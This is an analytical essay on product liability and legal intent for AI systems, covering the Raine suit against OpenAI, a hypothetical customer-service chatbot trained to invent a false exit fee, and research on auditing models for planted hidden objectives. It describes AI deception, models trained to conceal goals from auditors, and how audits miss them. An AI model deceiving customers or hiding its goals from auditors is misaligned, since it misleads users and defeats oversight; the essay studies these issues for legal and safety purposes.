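According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI stated in a filing that November that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI had also accused Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Terms of use do not settle the matter, because a maker also has to consider foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that some unhappy teenagers will talk to a chatbot about suicide.

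The later rulings have been procedural. On 3 February, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate Raine with 11 other suits. OpenAI supported the request and the Raine family opposed it. The court also stayed the cases, including any challenges to the claims themselves, until a coordinating judge could take over.

In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg did not think the parallel state proceedings would resolve all the claims. The man's estate brought the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither ruling decided whether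 ChatGPT was defective. A law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), says the claimants are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation.

### Is a model defective if it breaks its developer's rules?

The Raine family treats the Model Spec as a dangerous design that ChatGPT followed. In another case, a model might break good rules. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that its model must never deceive users and trains the model carefully, but researchers show after its release that it regularly deceives users when this helps it finish a task. If the published rule is the intended design, the model departs from it, and the developer would be strictly liable for a manufacturing defect despite its care. OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and Microsoft's draft code of conduct could all raise this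 question, though a draft is poor evidence of the design of a model already on sale.

The wording of the test initially favors a claimant. In an interview that Edelson PC quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company writes the Model Spec to show people "how we intend for the model to behave". California's wording may help a claimant even more, because the court in Barker described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's "intended result" or from other units of the same product. The dishonest model in the example differs from the honest one its developer intended.

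Training also resembles a factory process in that engineers choose the data and the reward but not the billions of parameters that result. The usual reasons for strict liability apply too. Users cannot inspect a model for hidden goals, while the developer can test it and spread the cost of injuries across all customers.

A whole production run can depart from a plan, so the developer could not rule out a manufacturing defect just by pointing out that every copy of the model is the same. That would be the developer's first answer, and it is a reasonable one, because a manufacturing defect is usually a fault in one kettle or one batch that the others do not have.

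A product's design is distinct from its maker's aim for it. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), a widow blamed faulty wiring for the crash of her husband's F-16 fighter jet. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished a product that was not built as its maker intended from one that was built as intended but had unwanted results. Only the first has a manufacturing defect. An AI model that deceives people looks more like the second, even if nobody wanted it to deceive them, because its developer chose the data, reward and training method and deliberately released the resulting parameters.

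Without this distinction, design defects would almost disappear as a separate category. Kettle makers don't intend to burn their customers. If a general promise of a "safe, cool handle" counted as the intended design, every hot handle would be a manufacturing defect, and nobody would need to ask whether a better handle was possible.

A claimant might try to avoid this problem by treating each reply as a separate product. One deceptive reply among a million honest ones would then be like one exploding bottle from a bottling plant. But this would make developers strictly liable for every harmful mistake in a reply, and it fits badly with Garcia, where the court excluded ideas and expressions from product liability.

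Broad or conflicting rules can also make the intended design hard to establish. If one rule requires a model to stay in a conversation and another forbids it from enabling self-harm, it may be impossible to say which behaviour was intended.

Developers might also argue that strict liability would punish them for publishing clear rules, so they would publish vague ones instead. This is a real risk, because detailed rules help users and regulators. But vague rules would protect a developer less than it might expect, because claimants can seek its internal rules through the courts, and under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, providers already have to tell the AI Office how they intend a model to operate.

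On balance, a court should treat an unintended goal as a design matter if training went as the developer planned. The result should be different if an engineer's typing error reversed the reward, so that the program penalised honest replies, or if an operator installed the wrong file of parameters. The product then departs from the developer's plan, much like a kettle with a missing screw. A claimant needs the training plan and the records of what happened to tell these situations apart, because tests of the finished model alone would not be enough.

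Published rules are still valuable evidence for a design claim. A rule against deception shows that the developer had thought about the risk, so the developer could hardly call deception unforeseeable. The rule may also influence what consumers expect. Published rules also limit the developer's defenses, because arguing that the model broke them supports a manufacturing defect claim, while arguing that it followed them means defending the rules as a safe design. American claimants can usually plead manufacturing and design defects in the alternative, so they do not have to know whether the model followed the rules when they sue.

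### "The AI did it"

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI includes the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", so it covers systems whose objectives nobody wrote down.

The law does not by itself make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove a defect or negligence, and the defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. The telecoms company could not defend itself by arguing that the cancellation chatbot invented the fee on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected the chatbot to do so. That argument might defeat a claim that depends on foreseeability.

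The two arguments can rest on the same facts. An expert might testify that the false fee emerged from training without anyone choosing it. Under AB 316, the company should not be able to use that testimony to blame the chatbot, but it probably could use it to show how hard the behaviour was to predict. Judges may have to explain the difference carefully to juries, especially since some people are ready to blame a machine.

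AB 316 would probably make little difference to OpenAI's reported defence in Raine. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and the law still allows that argument.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has a single test of defect. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive expressly covers software. It applies to products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

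Member states have until the same day to bring their laws into line, and claimants will sue under those national laws. If a state is late, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can. States may not make their rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, and the most important exception is for defects that nobody could have discovered.

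A product's purpose has a smaller role in EU product liability law than in the AI Act. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) list intended purpose as one of several things that affect how much safety the public can expect. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

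Several provisions are well suited to cases involving unintended goals. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects the product. Recital 32 says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for harm that behaviour causes. An EU claimant therefore has little need to argue about whether the developer's published rules are the product's intended design. The rules matter mainly as part of how the developer presents the product, which can raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

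A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software under its control, including machine-learning algorithms, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

#### Getting and weighing the evidence

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this considerably easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For a chatbot, that could include the reward, the conversation logs and test results. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its records. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

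A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A failure to include legally required logging counts.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the product is likely to be defective.

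The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last one may matter most for AI, because a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. A claimant with good evidence of a harmful pattern could therefore win without showing whether it came from a learned goal, a bad verbal habit or something else. These rules help people who sue for compensation, but a regulator has to use its own powers to get the same evidence.

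#### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. It applies for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its model has to keep up with new ways of testing it.

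Whether this defence works for an unintended goal depends on how a court describes the defect. The developer has a good case if the defect is one particular goal that no existing test could reveal. If the defect is instead the model's general ability to develop dangerous behaviour, the defence would almost always fail, because researchers have known about that problem for years. Recital 32 supports the broader description. But that description would leave developers of learning systems almost unable to use a defence that the directive gives to all manufacturers, so a court will probably ask whether the particular behaviour was discoverable.

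Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product in the public interest. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all. The same undiscoverable goal could therefore lead to compensation in one member state but not in another.

### The cancellation chatbot and the hot router

Customers who stayed because of the false fee could not use the EU directive to get their money back. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. American product liability law also excludes most purely financial losses, leaving them to contract and consumer law.

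Product liability becomes relevant if we change the example slightly. Suppose a customer wants to leave because the company's router keeps overheating. The chatbot has learned that reassuring customers makes them more likely to stay, so it tells this customer that the router is perfectly safe. The customer keeps using it, and the router starts a kitchen fire.

In a second version, the company has fixed the chatbot's reward so that it also depends on whether its answers are true. All the routers are safe during training, and the chatbot learns to say so. The company then stops training it and introduces a router that overheats, but the chatbot keeps giving the same reassurance.

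| Test | Reward for keeping customers | Repaired reward, new router |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Weak, because training went as planned and only the instruction to be accurate points the other way | Slightly stronger, because the reward also aimed at accuracy, but training still went as planned |
| Design defect | Strong, because the reward ignored truth | Arguable, because the company could have arranged for the chatbot to receive current safety information |
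| Inadequate warnings | Good, if a clear warning would have led the customer to check | Good, if the company could have foreseen that the chatbot's information would go out of date |
| Consumer expectations | Strong, because customers expect a company's own chatbot not to call a dangerous router safe | Equally strong |
| EU directive | Strong, because the public can expect safe advice and the company controls the software | Strong, because the company could have updated the chatbot |

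For the design claim, the customer could propose a reward that depends on truth as well as retention. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* had such a reward, so the design is possible. That agent still made some unsupported statements, but an alternative design only has to reduce the risk. The company might object that an honest chatbot would keep fewer customers. A court should give this objection little weight, because a company has no legitimate interest in keeping customers by misleading them about a fire risk.

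The American claims also face the difficulty that a court might not treat the chatbot as a product. Character A.I. was an app that people downloaded, and some paid $9.99 a month for it, whereas a free helper on a telecoms company's website looks more like part of a service. The customer would have a better argument if a software firm had sold the chatbot to the telecoms company. This matters less in the EU, where a company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

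An EU court might still ask whether the customer's complaint is about information rather than a product. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper with inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. The customer's best answer, which resembles the reasoning in Garcia, is that the complaint is about software that training had made likely to reassure people falsely, and that the directive treats AI systems as products.

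The new directive may apply even if the company launched the chatbot before 9 December 2026 and argues that only the old directive covers it. Continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change. If EU or national safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also increase the risk or create a new hazard. An unintended goal that emerges in 2027 could easily meet these conditions. In the second version of the example, the chatbot has stopped learning, so a launch before 9 December 2026 would probably keep it under the old directive.

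The company would have trouble showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, because it could have found the pattern by comparing a sample of the chatbot's replies with its own reports of overheating routers. It also couldn't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the router's manufacturer. Under the directive, when two companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from either one. The companies can then argue between themselves about who should bear the cost.

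## Formal definitions of intention and goals

A claim for damages after a kitchen fire can succeed without proof of intent, but a prosecutor in a spoofing case must prove that the orders were placed with intent to cancel them. If a trained system places the orders, someone has to decide what it would mean for that system to intend anything. Researchers have proposed definitions of intention that do not depend on the system having a mind, and a court or regulator could use them. These definitions cover only the system's intentions, so whether anyone at the company shared them has to be established separately.

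### Aims and near-certain side effects

In 2022 the researcher Hal Ashton published definitions of intent for algorithms, based mainly on English criminal law. That law distinguishes direct intent, where a person aims at an outcome, from oblique intent, where a person foresees an outcome as virtually certain without aiming at it. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance directly intends to collect the money and obliquely intends the passengers' deaths.

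Under Ashton's definition, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result, even if success is unlikely.
- It aims at the result.

The last condition doesn't resolve the difficulty, because it is no easier to say what an algorithm aims at than what it intends. Ashton therefore proposes that a system aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result. For a trading system, an investigator could disable cancellation in a simulated market and see whether the large orders stop. Even if they did, the test would not be conclusive, because a cautious trader who only wants the option to cancel would also hold back.

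A system also directly intends every step it must take to achieve its aim. It obliquely intends a side effect that is almost certain to follow, unless its aim was to prevent that result. For example, a surgical robot that operates to save a dying patient, with little chance of success, does not intend the patient's death, either directly or obliquely.

Suppose the cancellation chatbot aims to keep customers by making them falsely believe there is a fee. It then directly intends both that they stay and that they hold the false belief. The extra bills, €150 per customer in the earlier example, are a side effect. Mentioning the fee changes the decision of only about 15 in every 100 wavering customers, so the bills are far from certain at that point, but they are nearly certain if the claim persuades a customer to stay. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect that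 is nearly certain once its aim succeeds, so the chatbot obliquely intends the bills. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge would probably exclude them, because it requires that the conduct itself be practically certain to cause the result.

Foresight is harder to check. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning contain no explicit model that predicts the consequences of their actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which people intend an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, and a reward can plausibly stand in for the want. The paper concedes that "belief" may be a stretch here, and turns to another of Duff's tests, whether the action would have failed if the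 outcome had not followed. The chatbot's reward is zero for every customer who leaves, so it seems easy to tell when an action has failed by the training objective, but the goal the chatbot learned may be different.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing intention to an AI system from its designer's indirect intent, or even from outcomes the designer could reasonably have foreseen. This helps little when the system has a goal its designer did not intend, because evidence about the designer cannot show what the system learned. Foreseeability is also normally the test for negligence rather than intention.

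### Would another action have been just as good?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the fullest definition so far. Under this definition, a system intends to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would be just as good, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

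The refined definition allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, since someone may give to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome only in circumstances where its action affects whether that outcome occurs.

The formal version uses a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others. Call the system's actual way of behaving π, an alternative π̂, and its total utility U. The system intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if

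E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y in W fixed as under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. The left side is the average utility of what the system actually does. The right side is the average utility of the alternative, once someone has guaranteed the outcomes that the actual behaviour would have produced.

The chatbot's earlier numbers show how this works. Let π be citing the fee and π̂ telling the truth, and let the utility be 1 for each customer who stays. Citing the fee yields 0.75 on average and telling the truth yields 0.60, so the condition fails as things stand. Now guarantee that the 15 in every 100 customers whom only the fee would keep will stay in any case. The truth then yields 0.75 as well, and the condition holds. Guaranteeing fewer than 15 would not be enough. So the chatbot intends to keep those 15, but not the 60 who would have stayed anyway. (This assumes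 that the fee drives nobody away.)

| Outcome of the false fee | Ashton's definitions | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The customer stays because of it | Directly intended | Intended |
| The customer believes there is a fee | Directly intended, as a necessary means | Intended, as a means |
| The customer pays another €150 | Obliquely intended | Not intended, because the reward counts customers and not payments |

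The last row matters to a regulator concerned mainly with harm because Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent. Under their definition, a system could seriously harm people as a predictable by-product of its actions without intending to.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same definition to a system's design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This test makes sense for the telecoms company's engineers, who chose the reward in order to keep customers. It doesn't settle whether the fee was intentional, because the fee was not a reason for any design choice.

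### Reading an intention from behaviour

An enforcer usually doesn't know a system's utility or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which needs neither. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if its behaviour changes when an investigator fixes that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition under two conditions, which no real chatbot fully meets: the system behaves optimally under every such change, and it departs from its alternative behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

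Researchers tested the definition on the game-playing agents that learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting a coin. When they put the coin in front of such an agent, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin was put in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

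Researchers tested the language model GPT-4 by changing its prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". The "apple" case was a control, which showed that GPT-4 did not stop just because the user had named a fruit.

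In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the test went wrong because the sentence did more than fix the outcome.

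### The test on the cancellation chatbot

The numbers in this test are invented. An authority runs 3,000 conversations with a copy of the chatbot. In each, the customer asks what it costs to leave, and the account record shows a tariff without an exit fee. Only the customer's situation varies.

| What the chatbot reads about the customer | False fee, out of 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Is thinking of leaving | 400 |
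| Has left for good and moved abroad | 40 |
| Has just renewed for two years | 50 |

The chatbot states the false fee 40% of the time when the customer is wavering, but only 4% of the time when the customer has already left. This gap of 36 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the sampling error is only about 3 points either way. Ignorance is also unlikely to explain it, because the chatbot gives the right answer 96% of the time once the customer has left. If 4% is its ordinary error rate, about nine in ten of its false statements to wavering customers depend on there being a customer to keep.

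The two control situations correspond to different definitions. In one, the customer has left for good, so the outcome is impossible, as in Ashton's substitute for an aim; in the other, the customer has renewed, so the outcome is certain, as Ward and colleagues require. Both are worth running because an odd feature of one, such as the past tense, is unlikely to appear in the other.

If the rate had not dropped, that would have been weaker evidence than it seems. A system whose only goal is to keep customers neither gains nor loses by lying to one who has left, so it would start telling the truth only if it had another reason to, such as the instruction to be accurate.

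A large drop still has several possible explanations, one of which is that the chatbot has a trained reflex. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. The researchers suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. The equivalent for the chatbot is the earlier test with a customer who already knows that there is no fee. If the chatbot repeats the claim to that customer anyway, this would suggest a reflex.

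Changing the sentence may also have changed what the chatbot believes. Smith and colleagues show that prompts sometimes seem to alter a model's beliefs, making an apparent lie better described as an honest mistake. For example, the chatbot might take a closed account to mean that the final bill is settled, and so answer a slightly different question when it says "no fee". Keeping the account record identical and including the customer who has renewed both help address this possibility. The chatbot might also treat the whole conversation as fiction, and changing the customer's situation would not reveal that.

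The drop also does not show where the goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a similar comparison between falsehoods that benefit the model and falsehoods that do not. In a simulated stock-trading task, a model that has traded on inside information protects its gains by denying it, whereas one that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. A preference for the beneficial falsehood is evidence that the model answers partly to mislead the recipient. Shkolnikov adds that this preference does not show that the model devised the strategy itself, because the training data or the prompt may have supplied it.

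An enforcer should care where the strategy came from, for a more practical reason than Shkolnikov's. If the prompt supplied it, the evidence points to whoever wrote the prompt, and if training did, to whoever trained the model. A company gains little by arguing that its chatbot did not come up with the deception itself.

### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

The test above gives an answer for one suspected outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For every level of competence, the method works out how a system with that goal would behave if it were otherwise as random as possible. It then takes the version that best predicts the real system's choices and compares its predictions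 with random guessing.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it with probability q. The score is

q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. The score falls as a goal gets easier to achieve, because success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. If nearly every customer stays whatever the chatbot says, a high retention rate is poor evidence that the chatbot is trying to keep them.

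The score is very lenient toward the invented chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can either state the fee or tell the truth. With wavering customers, it states the fee 40% of the time, so q is 0.4 and the score is only 0.02. Worse, because it chooses the more effective reply less than half the time, the best-fitting version of the goal is the reverse one, and the chatbot looks mildly inclined to lose customers.

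The trouble is the comparison with a coin toss. A chatbot with no interest in keeping anyone would not invent a fee half the time. If the 4% rate serves as the baseline instead, the gain in predictive accuracy is

0.4 ln(0.40/0.04) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.96) ≈ 0.64.

This is closer to what an enforcer wants to know, but it is no longer the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. They warn that a low score may reflect the choice of variables, and that finding no evidence of a goal does not show that there is none. They also note that observational data alone is not enough to compute the score, which requires trying out different behaviour in the system's environment. An authority that has only the company's conversation logs could not use it.

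The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a different scale. Its "intention quotient" measures how far a system's probability of reaching an outcome lies between the lowest and highest that any behaviour could achieve. With the invented numbers, a chatbot that always told the truth would keep 60% of wavering customers, and one that always cited the fee would keep 75%. The actual chatbot keeps 66%, which is 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest, so its quotient is 0.4. The same chatbot looks fairly purposeful on one measure and almost aimless on another, which is a good reason not to write any single threshold into law.

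Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MacDermott's mix up goals and ability. A system may do badly at something because it can't do it, not because it isn't trying. Their own measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its ability − random performance).

Testing language models on the parts of a task separately gave an estimate of their ability. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Most models took fewer measurements than when their only task was to estimate a block's height. Most were not fully goal-directed in this sense, although the tests date from spring 2025 and the models are now old.

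The distinction is useful to a regulator because a chatbot that is bad at keeping customers may pursue that goal as strongly as one that is good at it. But Everitt and colleagues measure how far a model pursues a goal that somebody has given it, so an investigator looking for an unintended goal has to guess the goal first.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Guessing is harder than it sounds, and for a reason that no amount of observation removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts: a reward, meaning what someone wants, and a planner, meaning how they turn wants into actions. An observer sees only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are three readings of the cancellation chatbot:

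- It wants to keep customers and is good at it.
- It wants to lose customers and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these replies.

All three readings predict the same replies in every possible test. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest reading does not work either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The reversed reading is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs, and readings with a fixed rule and no goal are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the readings people find reasonable are more complicated.

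Choosing between the readings therefore requires assumptions about how rational the system is, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also leaves this choice to the investigator. It is just as high for a system that always defeats a goal as for one that always achieves it, so the investigator has to decide whether the system is pursuing the goal or its opposite.

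Even if a system is assumed to be rational, its past behaviour may not show what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a system acts optimally on an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's actions where people have observed it. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses treatments well for ordinary patients. Two different internal models fit everything it has done, but they recommend opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Observation sometimes rules out some decisions in new conditions, but it often leaves more than one possible. An authority worried about what the chatbot tells customers in debt should therefore test it on customers in debt.

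*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry. The paper also shows that the causal models become unmanageable when several agents react to one another, as a chatbot and a suspicious customer do.

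It often makes no legal difference how finely a goal is described, such as whether the chatbot aims to keep customers or to keep their payments. But it matters a great deal whether the chatbot aims to keep customers by deceiving them. The definition by Ward and colleagues helps here because it treats the customers' false belief as intended in its own right.

### Proof to the law's own standard

The law has never required certainty about intent, so these results do not rule out legal findings about an AI system's objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too. Michael Coscia's trading records are consistent with a man who wanted his large orders filled and was very bad at getting them filled, but no jury would take that explanation seriously. As Mukherjee and Chang note, courts routinely infer intent from patterns of conduct. A civil claimant usually has to show only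 that an explanation is more likely than not, and a prosecutor has to exclude reasonable doubt, not every explanation that is mathematically possible.

This reply is less convincing for a chatbot, because it relies on jurors sharing their assumptions about rationality with the people they judge. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share these assumptions from the fact that they often agree about one another's motives. Jurors have less reason to trust the same assumptions about a language model, which can write a good legal argument and then fail at something a child could do. "It must have known better" is therefore a riskier inference about a chatbot than about a sales agent.

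Unlike an observer of people, an investigator of a chatbot has a record of the training process, which strengthened whichever replies kept customers. This record makes it very implausible that the chatbot secretly wants to lose customers. But it doesn't distinguish between goals that would have earned the same reward in training, so the investigator still needs tests in which those goals lead to different replies.

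An investigator can also run more tests on an AI system than on a human suspect. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varies features of a model's environment to find which ones cause unsanctioned actions, and reports more such actions when the model faces a threat or a conflict between goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to how a particular maze looked.

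They also found that when the maze contained a key with no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could easily mislead an investigator, but it is not enough evidence to conclude that the model had a goal of collecting keys. Keys may usually matter in the games and stories it learned from. Similarly, a chatbot might keep mentioning exit fees because most telecoms contracts have them. An investigator could test whether it does so to keep customers by comparing what it tells those who are thinking of leaving with what it tells those who have already left.

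Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. They think behavioural tests need this kind of support, partly because a system with the wrong goal might behave well whenever that was useful. Researchers can use models with planted goals to check whether such methods can find a goal that investigators haven't been told about.

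For now, an authority that relies on behaviour should state its assumptions so that the company can challenge them. For the chatbot, it assumes that the system doesn't systematically work against its own goal, that it can use the account record, and that it behaves the same way in tests as with customers. The company's best option is to challenge the third assumption by showing that its logs of real conversations differ from the test results. If they don't, the company needs another explanation that predicts 40% for wavering customers, 4% for those who have left and 5% for those who have renewed.

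## Experiments on finding goals nobody intended

Testing the cancellation chatbot for a false fee is fairly easy once customers have complained about one. It is harder to find a goal that nobody suspects, and a search that turns up nothing may just have been poor. Researchers study this problem by planting a goal in a model, so that they know the right answer, and asking other people to find it.

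### Searching for a planted goal

The AI company Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025, under the title *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. It involved reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave a language model the goal of pleasing these graders, whatever the graders' faults:

1. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed faults in reward models. One supposed fault was a liking for recipes that contain chocolate.
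2. They rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the faults.
3. They trained it not to reveal the goal when people asked about it.

The model then exploited the other five faults too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A single goal explains this behavior, while 47 separate habits would not.

Four teams looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only send messages to the model and did not identify the goal. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to get revealing answers from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret.

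A single failure by one team is too little evidence to show how much the extra access helped. The training data also made the search easier than it would be in most real cases, because it included documents about the faults the model had learned to exploit. The telecoms company's records, by contrast, don't describe a policy of inventing fees. An expert would find a reward for every customer who stays, which suggests where to look. The expert would also find conversation logs in which the false fee becomes more common as training goes on.

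If an expert finds a goal this way, it could be strong evidence in court, because the other side can check it. Someone who knows a model's goal should be able to predict what the model will do in untried situations. Suppose an expert says that the cancellation chatbot is trying to keep customers. Its reward counted customers, not payments, so it should have no reason to mislead someone who only wants to switch to a cheaper tariff. If it invents a fee for these customers too, the expert has probably identified the wrong goal, or the chatbot invents fees out of habit. The expert should write the prediction down before running the test, so that the company can't say the theory was fitted to the results.

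A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, especially if the experts had limited access. A company could hire an auditor, put it in the same position as the fourth team by letting it use only the public website, and then show the authority a clean report.

### Automated auditors

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of search into a standard test. Each of its 56 language models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models with various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model being investigated.

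The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Better adversarial training, in which a model is trained to resist attempts to expose it, made the audits harder still.

This is a problem for an expert witness, because an American federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence considers, among other things, how often the method goes wrong. An error rate from *AuditBench* would apply to models trained in a certain way, but the cancellation chatbot learned from a reward. The chatbot might be easier to audit than those models because nobody trained it to hide anything, or harder because an unintended goal need not resemble any behaviour that a researcher would think of planting.

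Testing an auditor only on models that have a hidden behaviour also can't show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose an automated auditor detects 80% of the chatbots that have a hidden goal, but also reports one in 10% of those that have none. If an authority runs it on 1,000 chatbots, of which 50 have a hidden goal, it will produce 40 correct reports and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its reports will be correct. If the authority tests only chatbots that have attracted complaints, and half of these have a hidden goal, about 89% of the reports will be correct. Automated audits are therefore a good way to choose which systems to investigate, and they can support a case that already has other evidence, but a fine based on an automated audit alone would be easy to challenge.

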